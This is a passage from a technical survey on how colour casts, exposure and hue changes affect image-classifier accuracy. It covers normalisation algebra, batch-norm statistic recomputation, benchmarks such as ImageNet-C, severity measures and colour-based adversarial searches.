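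The effect of changing phones also depends on whether the user needs a precise measurement or only a category. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026) estimated the cloudiness of water from photographs. Models fitted to Samsung pictures gave readings on Huawei pictures that were too low by 6.8 units on average, but 97.1% of the answers were right when the task was only to tell whether the water was above or below 5 units. A mild colour cast can likewise leave a classifier's label unchanged if the error it causes is too small to move the image into another category.

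### Exposure and lighting

Most recent tests with real cameras vary the amount of light more than its colour. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park et al., 2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 photographs of 2,000 pictures displayed on a screen. The photographs differ in room lighting (on or off), shutter speed, aperture and sensor sensitivity. ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original pictures correctly but only 32.2% of the photographs taken with automatic exposure. It reached 80.1% with the best manual settings, although those settings were identified from the test results.

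In the same study, digital colour changes were a poor substitute for such photographs in training. A ResNet-50 trained with only cropping, resizing and flipping scored 49.6% on ImageNet-ES. Adding colour jitter and two other simple pixel operations raised this to 50.4%, while replacing half of the training pictures with real photographs from the same set-up raised it to 55.8%. This is consistent with the results for RGB jitter, because poor exposure destroys detail and adds noise or blur, which recolouring does not imitate.

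Photographs of a glowing screen also understate the effect of room lighting. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second set of 192,000 photographs of things that do not emit light, taken under six lighting arrangements. The paper's system, Lens, tries several camera settings and keeps the picture that gets the highest softmax score from the network. This improved accuracy by up to 47.58% without changing the network. Lens adjusts only exposure, but the same method might work for choosing white-balance settings.

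For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) took 37,558 photographs of real objects, such as cups and keyboards, with one camera. Even the five best of the 23 classifiers they tested gave inconsistent answers for nearly 10% of the groups of almost identical pictures of the same scene at the same exposure. The camera's white balance setting was constant at each light level, so it cannot have caused the inconsistency. Some apparent sensitivity to colour in real photographs may therefore come from small differences in noise, blur or depth of field.

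Kotseruba and Tsotsos also examined the camera data stored with the images in 13 common datasets and found no record of white balance for most images. Afifi and Brown suspect that colour casts are rare in such datasets because people discard photographs with obviously wrong colours. This is hard to check directly without white balance records, although a program could estimate the casts from the images themselves.

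## How a colour shift changes a network's internal signals

A colour distortion changes the pixel values that enter a network, and each layer passes the change on to the next. Simple algebra gives the exact effect of a uniform overlay on the first layer. The evidence for deeper layers comes from experiments that measure or correct the internal signals.

### Normalisation and the first layer

Most ImageNet classifiers subtract the average of each channel and divide the result by a fixed standard deviation before the first layer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviations are 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) used these values in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*.

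Let z be a pixel's normalised value in one channel, μ and σ the average and standard deviation of that channel, and c the overlay's value. An overlay with opacity a changes z to

z' = (1 − a)z + a(c − μ)/σ

The second term is the same for every pixel. For pure green at an opacity of 0.4, it is −0.85 in red, +0.97 in green and −0.72 in blue. An average pixel, for which z is 0, shifts by these amounts. A white overlay at the same opacity shifts it by +0.90, +0.97 and +1.06, which is a larger total shift, yet white reduces accuracy much less than green does. The damage must therefore depend on how the network combines the three channels.

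A first-layer filter multiplies the normalised values under it by its weights and adds up the products. Call the result y, and let S_R, S_G and S_B be the sums of the filter's weights in the three channels. The overlay changes y to

y' = (1 − a)y + k

k = a[S_R(c_R − μ_R)/σ_R + S_G(c_G − μ_G)/σ_G + S_B(c_B − μ_B)/σ_B]

The constant k is the same across the image except at the borders, where the software usually pads with zeros. The three terms can cancel for a particular colour, but k is zero for every colour only if the filter's weights add up to zero within each channel.

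The table gives k at an opacity of 0.4 for three idealised filters. The first detects edges in brightness by subtracting the values on one side of a small area from those on the other, in the same way in all three channels. The second averages brightness, with a weight of 1/3 per channel. The third is colour-opponent, meaning some colours raise its response and others lower it. Its weights sum to 1 in green and −0.5 in each of red and blue.

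| Filter | Black | White | Green | Magenta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness edge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average brightness | −0.79 | +0.98 | −0.20 | +0.38 |
| Green against magenta | −0.03 | −0.01 | +1.76 | −1.79 |

The overlays affect the edge filter's response only by reducing contrast. Black and white overlays shift the brightness filter's response but hardly affect the colour-opponent filter's, while green and magenta overlays shift the colour-opponent response strongly. For the brown pixel (120, 80, 40), the green overlay changes the colour-opponent response from −0.05 to +1.73.

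A uniform tint adds a constant to the response of filters that respond to a plain area of colour, but it does not affect all colour filters this way. For example, a filter that detects a border between red and green can have positive red weights on one side and equal negative ones on the other, with the signs reversed in the green channel. Its weights then add up to zero in each channel, so the tint only weakens its response.

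If a matrix M mixes the three channels of every pixel, a filter with colour weights w responds to the new picture as a filter with weights Mᵀw would respond to the old one. Recolouring the picture is therefore equivalent to changing the filters' colour weights, apart from small effects of normalisation. A filter with equal weights in all three channels does not change under the cube rotation of hue, which preserves the channels' average, but can change under the HSV rotation, which does not preserve it.

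### Units that respond to colour

Trained networks contain many colour-sensitive units. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) examined VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they averaged up to 100 of the image patches that activated it most strongly. They counted the unit as colour-selective if the main variation among the colours in this average was away from the line of greys, which runs from black to white. About 40% of the 96 units in the first layer were colour-selective, compared with 30% of the 256 in the second and around 20% in the deeper layers. The number of colour-selective units per layer still grows, because the deeper layers have 512 units each.

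VGG-M's top-1 accuracy on a subset of ImageNet fell from 72.5% to 48.9% when the images were in greyscale. Rafegas and colleagues did not switch off the network's colour-selective units, so they did not show that those units caused the drop.

The small networks in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* developed a preference for green and magenta, and several control experiments help explain why. The study counted a unit as colour-opponent only if some plain hues raised its response above its response to a black image and others lowered it. No unit in an untrained network met this test, so the opponency is learned. Shifting the hues of the training images by 90° also shifted the preferred hues. Randomly shuffling the images' channels removed most of the colour opponency, but the units still responded to edges. Networks trained to read house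 numbers, a task in which colour matters little, also developed less colour opponency.

This suggests that green and magenta overlays may be so harmful to some networks because they push the most common kind of colour-opponent unit far outside its normal range. The evidence is indirect. The preference appeared in networks trained on the tiny images of CIFAR-10, and the versions trained on ImageNet were only 5% to 20% accurate. A direct test would adjust the weights of the green–magenta filters in a trained ResNet50 so that they sum to zero in each channel. If the hypothesis is right, green and magenta overlays should then do much less harm, although the change might also lower accuracy on undistorted images.

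### Batch normalisation with outdated statistics

In a ResNet, batch normalisation follows each convolution. It subtracts the mean m of a filter's responses, divides by their standard deviation s, and applies a learned scale and shift. During training, m and s come from the current batch of images, but afterwards the network uses fixed values that represent the whole training set (Wu and Johnson, 2021, *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*).

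The fixed values are wrong for tinted images. Under an overlay, the normalised response becomes

(y' − m)/s = (1 − a)(y − m)/s + (k − am)/s

The first term is the original signal at reduced contrast, and the second is an unwanted constant. For the green–magenta filter, applied to single pixels, m is close to 0 and the ImageNet colour variances published by ChainerCV imply that s is about 0.37. A green overlay therefore adds about 4.8 to the normalised response, and a magenta overlay subtracts about 4.9. ReLU, the next step in a ResNet, replaces negative values with zero. If the learned scale and shift are modest, the filter is active almost everywhere under the green overlay and almost nowhere under the magenta one. In both cases, most of the information about where the picture is greener or less green does not reach the next layer.

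The error disappears if the software recomputes the mean and standard deviation from images with the same overlay. The new mean is (1 − a)m + k and the new standard deviation is (1 − a)s, so

[y' − (1 − a)m − k] / [(1 − a)s] = (y − m)/s

The right-hand side is the normalised response to the original picture. The later layers therefore receive the same signals as before, apart from the effects of rounding, compression and the picture's borders. A uniform overlay destroys very little information, so recomputing the statistics should restore almost all of ResNet50's accuracy on pictures that share the same overlay. Hu and Shi did not test this on ImageNet-CV, though it would be easy to do.

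The correction cannot work as well for a hue rotation or a random mixture of channels, because these change the pattern of a filter's responses as well as their mean and spread.

### What happens when researchers recompute the statistics

Experiments that recompute the normalisation statistics provide causal evidence. They don't change the images or the trained weights, so any gain in accuracy must come from the corrected normalisation.

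Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*. In one layer of ResNet50, they found that batches of different photographs had similar statistics, and that adding noise to the photographs changed the statistics more. The statistics therefore depend more on the general look of the images than on their content. Recomputing them from only 32 distorted images raised ResNet50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%. Schneider and colleagues reached 50.7% using all the images with a given distortion, and found gains for all 25 networks they tested.

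ImageNet-C also has an additional distortion called "saturate", which changes colour saturation. Schneider and colleagues report that ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean images and 38.1% of images with this distortion. Recomputing the statistics lowers the second figure to 31.1%, so about half of the added error comes from outdated statistics, which are easy to correct.

The largest gains come from pathology, where laboratories stain tissue in slightly different colours. In *FUSION*, Chattopadhyay, Gehlot and Singhal (2022) trained EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, on tissue images from one medical centre and tested it on those from four others. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) in per cent. For the second row, a program matched the test images' colours to those of the training centre. For the last two rows, training included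 random changes to hue, saturation and value.

| Method | Centre 0 | Centre 1 | Centre 3 | Centre 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored statistics | 50.3 | 49.4 | 49.9 | 64.0 |
| Stored statistics, corrected images | 84.7 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 46.1 |
| Recomputed statistics | 92.6 | 71.3 | 87.6 | 92.1 |
| Colour augmentation, stored statistics | 93.3 | 75.3 | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| Colour augmentation, recomputed statistics | 94.7 | 83.8 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

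With the stored statistics, the network does little better than guessing at three of the centres. Recomputing the statistics raises its accuracy by 22 to 42 points without labels or further training. The images evidently still contained the information needed to classify the tissue, and the learned filters could still extract it. Centres may differ in more than their stains, for example in their scanners. Correcting the images' colours improved accuracy at three centres, which suggests that colour explains much of the problem there. However, the same correction lowered accuracy at the fourth centre, and another correction program hardly helped anywhere.

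Chattopadhyay and colleagues also mixed the old and new statistics. This raised accuracy by about one more point at three centres and lowered it slightly at the fourth. They chose the best mixing weight from four values, so these small differences are less reliable than the main result.

The images used to recompute the statistics must represent the whole test set. When they did not, for instance because some classes were missing, accuracy at centre 0 was only 53.5%. If a batch contains a single class, normalisation can remove the differences that distinguish that class from the others. The images must also share the same distortion. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled images with different distortions together, recomputing the statistics reduced ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) also found that continuous updating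 works only if the distortion persists over many consecutive images. The method therefore suits a camera with a constant colour cast better than a website that receives photographs from thousands of phones.

A single image can still help if the new statistics do not replace the old ones completely. Schneider and colleagues combined the stored mean μ_s with the mean μ_t of n test images:

μ = [N/(N + n)]μ_s + [n/(N + n)]μ_t

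With N = 16 and n = 1, the test image has a weight of 1/17. Even this small adjustment reduced ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 71.4% of AlexNet's.

Batch normalisation is not the underlying cause. Schneider and colleagues trained ResNets without it, and these did only slightly better on ImageNet-C than ResNets with stored statistics, and clearly worse than ResNets with recomputed ones. The shift in the signals presumably occurs in every network, but batch normalisation makes it easy to correct because it stores the expected values explicitly. Recomputing the statistics gave no benefit in networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, which suggests that very varied training data can prevent much of the mismatch. Results from older networks trained only on ImageNet may therefore overstate how much current models would gain.

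Instance normalisation instead computes the mean and standard deviation from each image separately. Placed after the first convolution, it would cancel a uniform overlay for the same algebraic reason, even if the overlay's colour differed from image to image. But it would also discard the image's overall colour and contrast, which can be useful clues. Batch-instance normalisation learns a balance between the two methods, but Afifi and Brown point out that its developers did not test it on wrong white balance.

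### Vision transformers

A vision transformer's first step, which turns each patch of the image into a vector, is also linear, so an overlay affects it in much the same way. An overlay with an opacity of 0.4 multiplies the part of each vector that depends on the picture by 0.6 and adds the same constant vector to every patch. The network also adds a code for each patch's position, which the overlay does not shrink, so the position code becomes larger relative to the picture content.

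Standard vision transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales each patch's vector using the mean and spread of that vector's own entries. It stores no statistics that could become outdated or be recomputed. Layer normalisation removes a change that is equal in all entries of the vector, and a change in the vector's overall length. A tint usually raises some entries and lowers others, and that pattern remains after normalisation. Later layers can learn to ignore it if the training images vary enough in colour.

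### Feature maps and attention maps

A feature map shows how strongly one filter responds at each point of an image. Kihara and colleagues rotated an image's hue in steps of 30° and visually compared the feature maps from the early layers of two ResNet-34 networks. Many maps in the ordinary network changed markedly with the hue, even in the first layer, but very few did in the student that learned only from the event-camera teacher. The researchers did not report how many maps changed in each network.

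Differences between the networks' first-layer filters fit this result. Kihara and colleagues found that the average correlation between a filter's red, green and blue weights was 0.549 in the ordinary network and 0.747 in the student taught only by the event teacher. A filter with similar weights in all three channels responds mainly to brightness, so a change of hue affects it less.

The main event-taught student is an exception. It is more robust to hue rotation than the ordinary network, yet its filter correlation is almost the same, at 0.544. A network can evidently become less sensitive to colour in later layers too. Schneider and colleagues also found that distortions affect more than the first layer. Across the ImageNet-C distortions, the statistics of ResNet-50 changed most in the early and late layers that reduce the size of the feature maps.

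Hu and Shi examined the end of the network using class activation maps, often called attention maps. These add up the final feature maps, each weighted by its contribution to the score of a chosen class, to show which parts of the picture support that class. Tinting a picture of a French loaf made the highlighted area disappear, and tinting a picture of a white stork moved it from the bird to other objects.

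These maps illustrate the errors without explaining them. In a ResNet, a class's score equals the average of its map plus a constant, so a lower score for "French loaf" means a fainter map on average. Hu and Shi chose the examples from misclassified pictures and do not say whether the maps are for the correct class or the predicted one. If they are for the predicted class, a map for a different class would naturally highlight different parts of the picture. A more informative test would compare maps for the correct class across all tinted pictures, including those the network still classified correctly.

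### Confidence and detection

A network can give a wrong answer on a recoloured picture a very high softmax score. In an experiment by Kantipudi and colleagues, DenseNet121 gave a recoloured picture of a car a score of 99.6% for "truck". Softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores, so if two classes are far ahead of the rest, a lead of 5.5 for one over the other is enough for 99.6%, however unusual the picture is.

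Outdated statistics appear to contribute to misplaced confidence. If a classifier is well calibrated, then, for example, 80% of the answers it scores at 80% are correct. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey of methods that adjust a model during use, reports that recomputing the batch statistics for each test batch improves calibration under covariate shift in general, not colour shift in particular. Confidence can still help to choose between versions of the same scene, as the camera system Lens does with different exposures.

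Detecting a tint is different from detecting an error. ResNet50 correctly classifies about half of the pictures under a pure green overlay, so a detector that flagged all of them would reject about as many right answers as wrong ones. The detector would also have to distinguish a green cast from an ordinary photograph of a lawn.

### Does distance from the training data predict the error?

A simple distance predicts the accuracy lost to uniform overlays well if it accounts for how the colour channels normally vary together. The table shows how far each overlay moves an average ImageNet pixel, in standard deviations. The first distance treats the three channels as independent. The second, the Mahalanobis distance, uses ChainerCV's variances along the dark–light, red–blue and green–magenta directions. The last column gives ResNet50's accuracy in per cent from the main results of Hu and Shi.

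| Overlay | Channels treated as independent | Mahalanobis distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.4 | 0.7 | 82.7 |
| Grey | 0.2 | 0.2 | 81.9 |
| White | 1.7 | 0.8 | 79.4 |
| Blue | 1.6 | 3.4 | 65.0 |
| Yellow | 1.5 | 3.1 | 63.8 |
| Cyan | 1.7 | 3.2 | 63.4 |
| Red | 1.4 | 3.1 | 62.8 |
| Green | 1.5 | 4.8 | 51.7 |
| Magenta | 1.6 | 4.9 | 49.3 |

The first distance is almost useless because it is the same for black and red overlays. The second distance divides the overlays into three groups with clearly different accuracies. Photographs often become lighter or darker in all three channels at once, so images with a black or white overlay remain close to familiar ones.

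The table covers only nine colours and one network, and the distance fits the conflicting results in Hu and Shi's depth table less well. In that table, the distance still separates neutral overlays from tinted ones, but of the six saturated colours, yellow does the most harm and green the least.

Schneider and colleagues measured distance inside the network instead. For each filter, they compared the stored mean and standard deviation (μ_s and σ_s) with those of the distorted images (μ_t and σ_t):

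W² = (μ_t − μ_s)²/σ_s² + (σ_t/σ_s − 1)²

They then averaged the distance over the layers of ResNet-50. Across the five severities of "saturate", the error rate rose almost in a straight line with this average distance, deviating from the line by 0.6 points on average, though five severities are a weak test of the fit. When they used the same line to predict the error rate for other digital distortions, such as JPEG compression and contrast changes, the predictions were off by 7 points on average.

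The line is also inaccurate for very small shifts. At a distance of zero, it predicts an error rate of 6.4%, but the network misclassifies 23.9% of clean images. The method needs many images with the same distortion, so it can detect that a camera's pictures have drifted from the training data but cannot identify which individual classifications are wrong.

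## Measuring severity, average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

The distance between a network's internal representations of the original and distorted images depends on the network, so it cannot serve as a shared scale for comparing classifiers. Researchers usually report the setting that produced the distortion, such as the number of levels added to an RGB channel, the opacity of an overlay or the angle of a hue rotation. These settings rank versions of the same distortion by strength, but a shift of 40 levels, an opacity of 40% and a rotation of 40° are not comparable.

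### Putting different distortions on one scale

One possible common unit is the visible size of the change. The straight-line distance in CIELAB between the original colour and the distorted one gives a rough measure of it:

ΔE = √[(ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²]

The table applies this formula to the brown pixel (120, 80, 40).

| Change | New pixel | Distance in RGB | Difference in CIELAB |
|---|---|---|---|
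| Add 40 to red | (160, 80, 40) | 40 | 20.2 |
| Add 40 to green | (120, 120, 40) | 40 | 28.7 |
| Add 40 to blue | (120, 80, 80) | 40 | 23.5 |
| Add 40 to all three | (160, 120, 80) | 69 | 16.1 |

The three single-channel changes are the same size in RGB, but in CIELAB the green one is 42% larger than the red one. Adding 40 to all three channels is the largest change in RGB but the smallest in CIELAB, because it lightens the brown without tinting it much. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) tries to hide adversarial changes from human viewers, and it measures them in CIELAB mainly because of this mismatch.

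A newer formula, CIEDE2000 (the ΔE 2000 that Afifi used), corrects some of CIELAB's unevenness. It splits the difference into lightness (L'), distance from grey (C') and hue (H'), and divides each part by a weight S that depends on the colours:

ΔE₀₀ = √[(ΔL'/S_L)² + (ΔC'/S_C)² + (ΔH'/S_H)² + R(ΔC'/S_C)(ΔH'/S_H)]

The factor R matters mainly for blues. By this formula, adding 40 to red, green or blue changes the brown pixel by about 11, 21 or 17 respectively, so the green change is almost twice the red one. *HueManity* (2025), a vision test for language models that accept images, used CIEDE2000 to design its pictures.

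Researchers disagree about the CIEDE2000 value at which two colours count as different to a viewer. *Shedding Light* (2026), a test of how well image generators handle lighting, sets the threshold at 6, while *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) sets it at 10. Both treat 1 as roughly the smallest visible difference. Reporting the value itself is therefore safer than using a label such as "barely visible". Colour-difference formulas compare only two colours at a time, so a value for a whole picture requires an average or a sum over its pixels.

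Hue angle is a particularly uneven scale because the effect of a rotation depends on saturation. Rotating the brown pixel by 180° in HSV gives (40, 80, 120), a CIELAB difference of 58. The greyer brown (90, 80, 70) has the same hue, but the same rotation changes it by only 15. Pixels even closer to grey, such as (81, 80, 79) and (79, 80, 81), can look the same although their hues are 180° apart. *Shedding Light* reports hue error only in its appendix, partly for this reason.

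Opacity is also an uneven measure of severity. At an opacity of 0.4, a black overlay changes the average ImageNet pixel by about 20 CIELAB units and a green one by about 66. CIELAB distance therefore separates a neutral overlay from a strong tint, which opacity cannot do, but it doesn't reliably predict a network's errors. Blue and magenta overlays also change the average pixel by about 66 units, yet in Hu and Shi's main table, blue lowers ResNet50's accuracy far less than green or magenta does. Red changes the pixel by only 46 units and still lowers accuracy slightly more than blue. CIELAB describes how strong a distortion looks to a person, and a network may be most sensitive to different colours.

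### Summarising the loss of accuracy

Accuracy drop and retained accuracy rank some networks differently. When De and Pedersen reduced the test images to 64 colours, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 54.7% and VGG19's from 72.4% to 70.2%. AlexNet has the smaller drop (2.0 points against 2.2), but VGG19 retains more of its accuracy (97.0% against 96.5%). The relative increase in error rate favours AlexNet more clearly, at 4.6% against 8.0% for VGG19.

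These gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but the same reversal occurs with much larger differences. With only the blue channel left, AlexNet falls from 56.7% to 0.9% and ResNet from 78.3% to 18.6%. AlexNet again has the smaller drop, 55.8 points against 59.7, although it now classifies almost no pictures correctly and ResNet still recognises nearly a fifth. A network cannot lose more points than it started with, so under severe distortions the drop makes weak networks look more robust than they are. Reports should always give the accuracies alongside any summary of them.

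If A(s) is the accuracy at severity s, the area under the severity curve summarises accuracy from no distortion up to a maximum S:

area = (1/S) ∫₀^S A(s) ds

Researchers measure accuracy at a few severities, join the points with straight lines and calculate the area as the average height of the curve. Hu and Shi tested ResNet50 with colour films, using only pictures it had classified correctly without a film. Its accuracy fell from 100% without a film to 45.4% at an opacity of 0.4 and 7.6% at 0.7. The area is 73% if the curve stops at 0.4 and 52% if it continues to 0.7. An area therefore can't be interpreted without its range, and it would also change if the horizontal axis showed CIELAB difference instead of opacity.

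A full hue rotation returns an image to its original hues, so the equivalent summary is the average accuracy over all angles. Kihara and colleagues plot the accuracy of their nine networks at each angle next to the drop from accuracy at 0°. Readers can therefore distinguish a network whose accuracy is already low at 0° from one whose accuracy drops a lot as the hue rotates.

### What ImageNet-C measures

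The best-known test of robustness to image distortions barely covers colour. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 distortions to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each. These include brightness and contrast but no tint, missing channel, hue rotation or white-balance error. They also include impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels over a picture without shifting its overall colour. The "saturate" test is one of four extra distortions that do not count towards the main score.

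The distortions differ in difficulty, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by AlexNet's. If E_s is the error rate at severity s, the corruption error for one distortion is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over the 15 main distortions, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100% by definition and ResNet-50 scores 76.7%. Relative CE subtracts each network's clean error rate from every term first, so it measures how much distortions increase a network's errors compared with AlexNet's. ResNet-50 averages 105% on this measure, which means that distortions add slightly more to its errors than to AlexNet's, on average. Its lower mCE therefore comes from making fewer errors on clean images.

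The few tests related to colour do not follow this pattern. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's average error rates as 56.5% for brightness, 85.3% for contrast and 65.8% for "saturate". Combining these with published results for ResNet-50 gives ResNet-50 a relative CE of about 64% for brightness, 88% for contrast and 64% for "saturate". ResNet-50 is therefore less sensitive than AlexNet to all three, and its poor average must come from other distortions. The mCE alone may therefore not show how well a classifier handles colour distortions.

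The five severity levels also have no common unit. Level 3 of brightness and level 3 of contrast are only the third settings on two separate lists. Level 5, the strongest, can be too strong to test recognition, and *SwordBench* (2026) leaves it out because it often hides the object. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different versions of the preparation procedure, so scores from different papers may not match exactly.

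### Finding the point of failure

Testing at five fixed levels measures how many pictures a network gets wrong at each level, but shows only roughly when a particular picture becomes too difficult. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) therefore use changes whose strength they can adjust continuously in *CNS-Bench*. They generate pictures of 100 ImageNet classes with Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text. For each class and type of change, they train a small set of extra weights and multiply it by a scale s. Raising s can turn light snowfall into a heavy covering while keeping most of the scene in place.

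The failure point of a picture is the smallest scale at which the classifier gives a wrong label:

s* = min{s : F(X(s)) ≠ y}

Here X(s) is the picture at scale s, F is the classifier's decision and y is the correct label. A histogram of failure points shows whether a network fails gradually or all at once. Failures under snow increased steadily with the scale, whereas most failures under a cartoon style occurred around a scale of 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that networks may start to label these cartoon-style pictures "comic book", an ImageNet class.

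The ranking of architectures can also change with severity. Under a painting style, an ordinary vision transformer did better than the other architectures at a low scale but worse at a high one. An average over all scales would not show this. The published set contains 192,168 images at six scales, including zero, so each failure can be located only to the nearest tested scale. Its 14 changes are styles and weather, and none affects only colour.

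The same method would be easier to use for colour. The overlay formula works at any opacity and needs no image generator, so a program could raise the opacity in steps of 0.01 and record the opacity at which each photograph is first misclassified. For hue, it could search in both directions from 0° for the smallest angle that causes an error. A network can misclassify a photograph at one setting and classify it correctly at a stronger one, so the share of photographs misclassified at least once by the stronger setting may exceed the error rate at that setting.

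Hendrycks and Dietterich use a related measure for ImageNet-P, a set of image sequences that change slightly from frame to frame. They count how often the predicted label changes between neighbouring frames. The ten types of change include brightness but not hue or tint. This measure can reveal instability that does not show up in accuracy, such as when a network switches between two wrong labels as the colour gradually changes.

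### The average colour, the worst colour and a searched colour

An average over colours answers a different question from the accuracy under the most harmful colour. If A_c is the accuracy under colour c and p_c is how often that colour occurs, the average accuracy is

Σ p_c A_c

Hendrycks and Dietterich define average-case robustness in terms of how often distortions occur in the real world, but nobody knows how often photographs have each possible colour cast. Test sets usually weight every colour equally, so the average accuracy depends on which colours the researchers chose.

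The table compares three networks using the main results of Hu and Shi. The figures are top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Undistorted | Average over 27 overlays | Worst overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 85.8 | 68.5 | 49.3 (magenta) |
| DenseNet | 82.1 | 70.8 | 62.7 (green) |
| GoogLeNet | 75.9 | 69.4 | 64.0 (cyan) |

In the table, ResNet50 is the most accurate network on undistorted photographs, DenseNet on average over the overlays, and GoogLeNet when each network is judged on its own worst overlay. Hu and Shi conclude that ResNet performs best, which is true of the undistorted photographs but not of the tinted ones as a whole. The networks had probably trained on these photographs, so the exact differences in accuracy are unreliable, but the table still shows that the choice of most accurate network depends on the measure.

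A stricter measure counts a picture as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every colour in the set, so the worst colour can differ from picture to picture. ResNet50 could score at most 49.3% on this measure, and probably less, because it will mislabel under green some pictures that it labels correctly under magenta. Searching all possible colours instead of a fixed list can lower the score but not raise it.

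Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, ran such a search on CIFAR-10. For each picture, a program tried up to 1,000 random shifts of hue and saturation, leaving HSV value unchanged, and stopped at the first error. VGG16's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%, and that of a network with adversarial training fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. The accuracy of another VGG16, trained on pictures with the same kind of random colour shift, fell less, from 89.9% to 69.1%.

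Most of VGG16's drop in accuracy comes from trying many colour shifts on each picture. The first try used a random hue shift alone, and VGG16 misclassified just over 14% of pictures. This implies an accuracy of roughly 80% to 86% after one random hue shift, compared with 5.7% after up to 1,000 tries that changed both hue and saturation. The first figure estimates accuracy under an arbitrary hue shift, and the second measures how often the network withstands someone who keeps trying. The number of tries therefore matters as much as the range of colours, and a search that stops too early will make a network look safer than it is.

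Small colour shifts can also greatly reduce accuracy. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) searched for a recolouring that changes all pixels of the same colour in the same way and similar colours similarly. Unlike Hosseini and Poovendran, they used the network's internal calculations to guide the search. When each RGB channel could change by at most about 25 levels, the accuracy of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.2% to 5.9%. When they set the limits in CIELUV, another colour space that approximates human perception, accuracy fell to 3.0% and the changes were less noticeable.

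By comparison, the colour-film test limited channel shifts to about 25 levels at an opacity of 0.1, and ResNet50 still classified 84.2% of the pictures correctly. The datasets and networks differ, but the gap in accuracy is so wide that the search must account for much of it.

Training improved accuracy in Laidlaw and Feizi's tests, but the networks still made many errors. A network trained on Laidlaw and Feizi's recoloured pictures scored 45.8% under the CIELUV search. TRADES, a form of adversarial training against small pixel changes, scored 59.2% under that search and 81.3% under the RGB search. The choice of colour space alone changed the measured accuracy of TRADES by 22 points, even though Laidlaw and Feizi chose limits that allow similar amounts of change overall.

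The TRADES result seems to conflict with the 8.4% that Hosseini and Poovendran found for adversarial training, probably because the changes differed in size. A smooth shift of 25 levels is close to the small changes used in such training, whereas a large hue rotation can move a channel by more than 100 levels. Kihara and colleagues similarly point out that adversarial training does not prepare a network for changes like hue rotation.

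Converting pictures to greyscale did not help either. A network trained with greyscale input scored 88.3% on clean pictures and 4.1% under the CIELUV search. The recolouring also changes lightness, which greyscale conversion preserves, so these results do not measure sensitivity to hue alone.

### Checks for a sound colour test

The test images should be new to the network, because otherwise the result may partly reflect memorisation of the training images, as it probably does for ImageNet-CV. Researchers should also say whether training included the distortion they are testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C distortions because doing so makes a network look more robust than it is.

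Every tint needs an achromatic control that changes brightness and contrast by a similar amount. This could be a grey overlay at the same opacity or, for a missing channel, an equally dark grey image.

The description of a distortion should include the exact formula, the opacity and what happens to values outside the valid range. Hosseini and Poovendran state that hue wraps round and saturation is limited to the range 0 to 1, so others can repeat their test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives clear ranges for hue, saturation and contrast, but its brightness formula adds a number between 0.3 and 1.7 to each pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, that would brighten every picture and turn many completely white. The program probably multiplies by the number instead, since the text calls it a factor, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

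The distortion should come before normalisation, as it does in Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments. Adding 0.1 to red on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 shifts it by 25.5 levels, but adding 0.1 after the usual ImageNet normalisation shifts it by only 0.1 × 0.229 × 255 = 5.8 levels. Similarly, setting a channel to 0 after normalisation sets it to its average value instead of black.

Estimating average accuracy under random distortions takes many draws. If accuracy varies as much between draws as it did in the fixed channel-mixing test of Kantipudi and colleagues, an average over 30 draws has a standard error of 2 percentage points, and reducing that to 1 point would take about 120 draws. The range of results is worth reporting as well as the average.

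Finally, people should check that the labels are still correct, especially at high severities and after a search. Hosseini and Poovendran judged the objects in their pictures to be recognisable but did not test this with other viewers. A modest sample can be enough. If people find no changed labels among 300 randomly chosen pictures, the true share of changed labels is probably below 1%. A user study for CNS-Bench found that about 1% of the pictures no longer showed the correct class.

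An automatic filter can bias the result if it removes difficult pictures along with wrongly labelled ones. Dünkel and colleagues checked two filters against human labels. The first used only CLIP's match between picture and text. It removed 36% of the valid pictures and made ResNet-50's accuracy drop look smaller than it was. Their own filter, which also compared each picture with its unaltered version, removed 12% of them.

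## Comparing architectures, model size and training recipes

The models compared in tests of colour distortion usually differ in size, training data and augmentation as well as architecture. Researchers still often conclude from these tests that one architecture is more robust than another, and some of the published conclusions do not match the accompanying tables.

### Six older networks on two test sets

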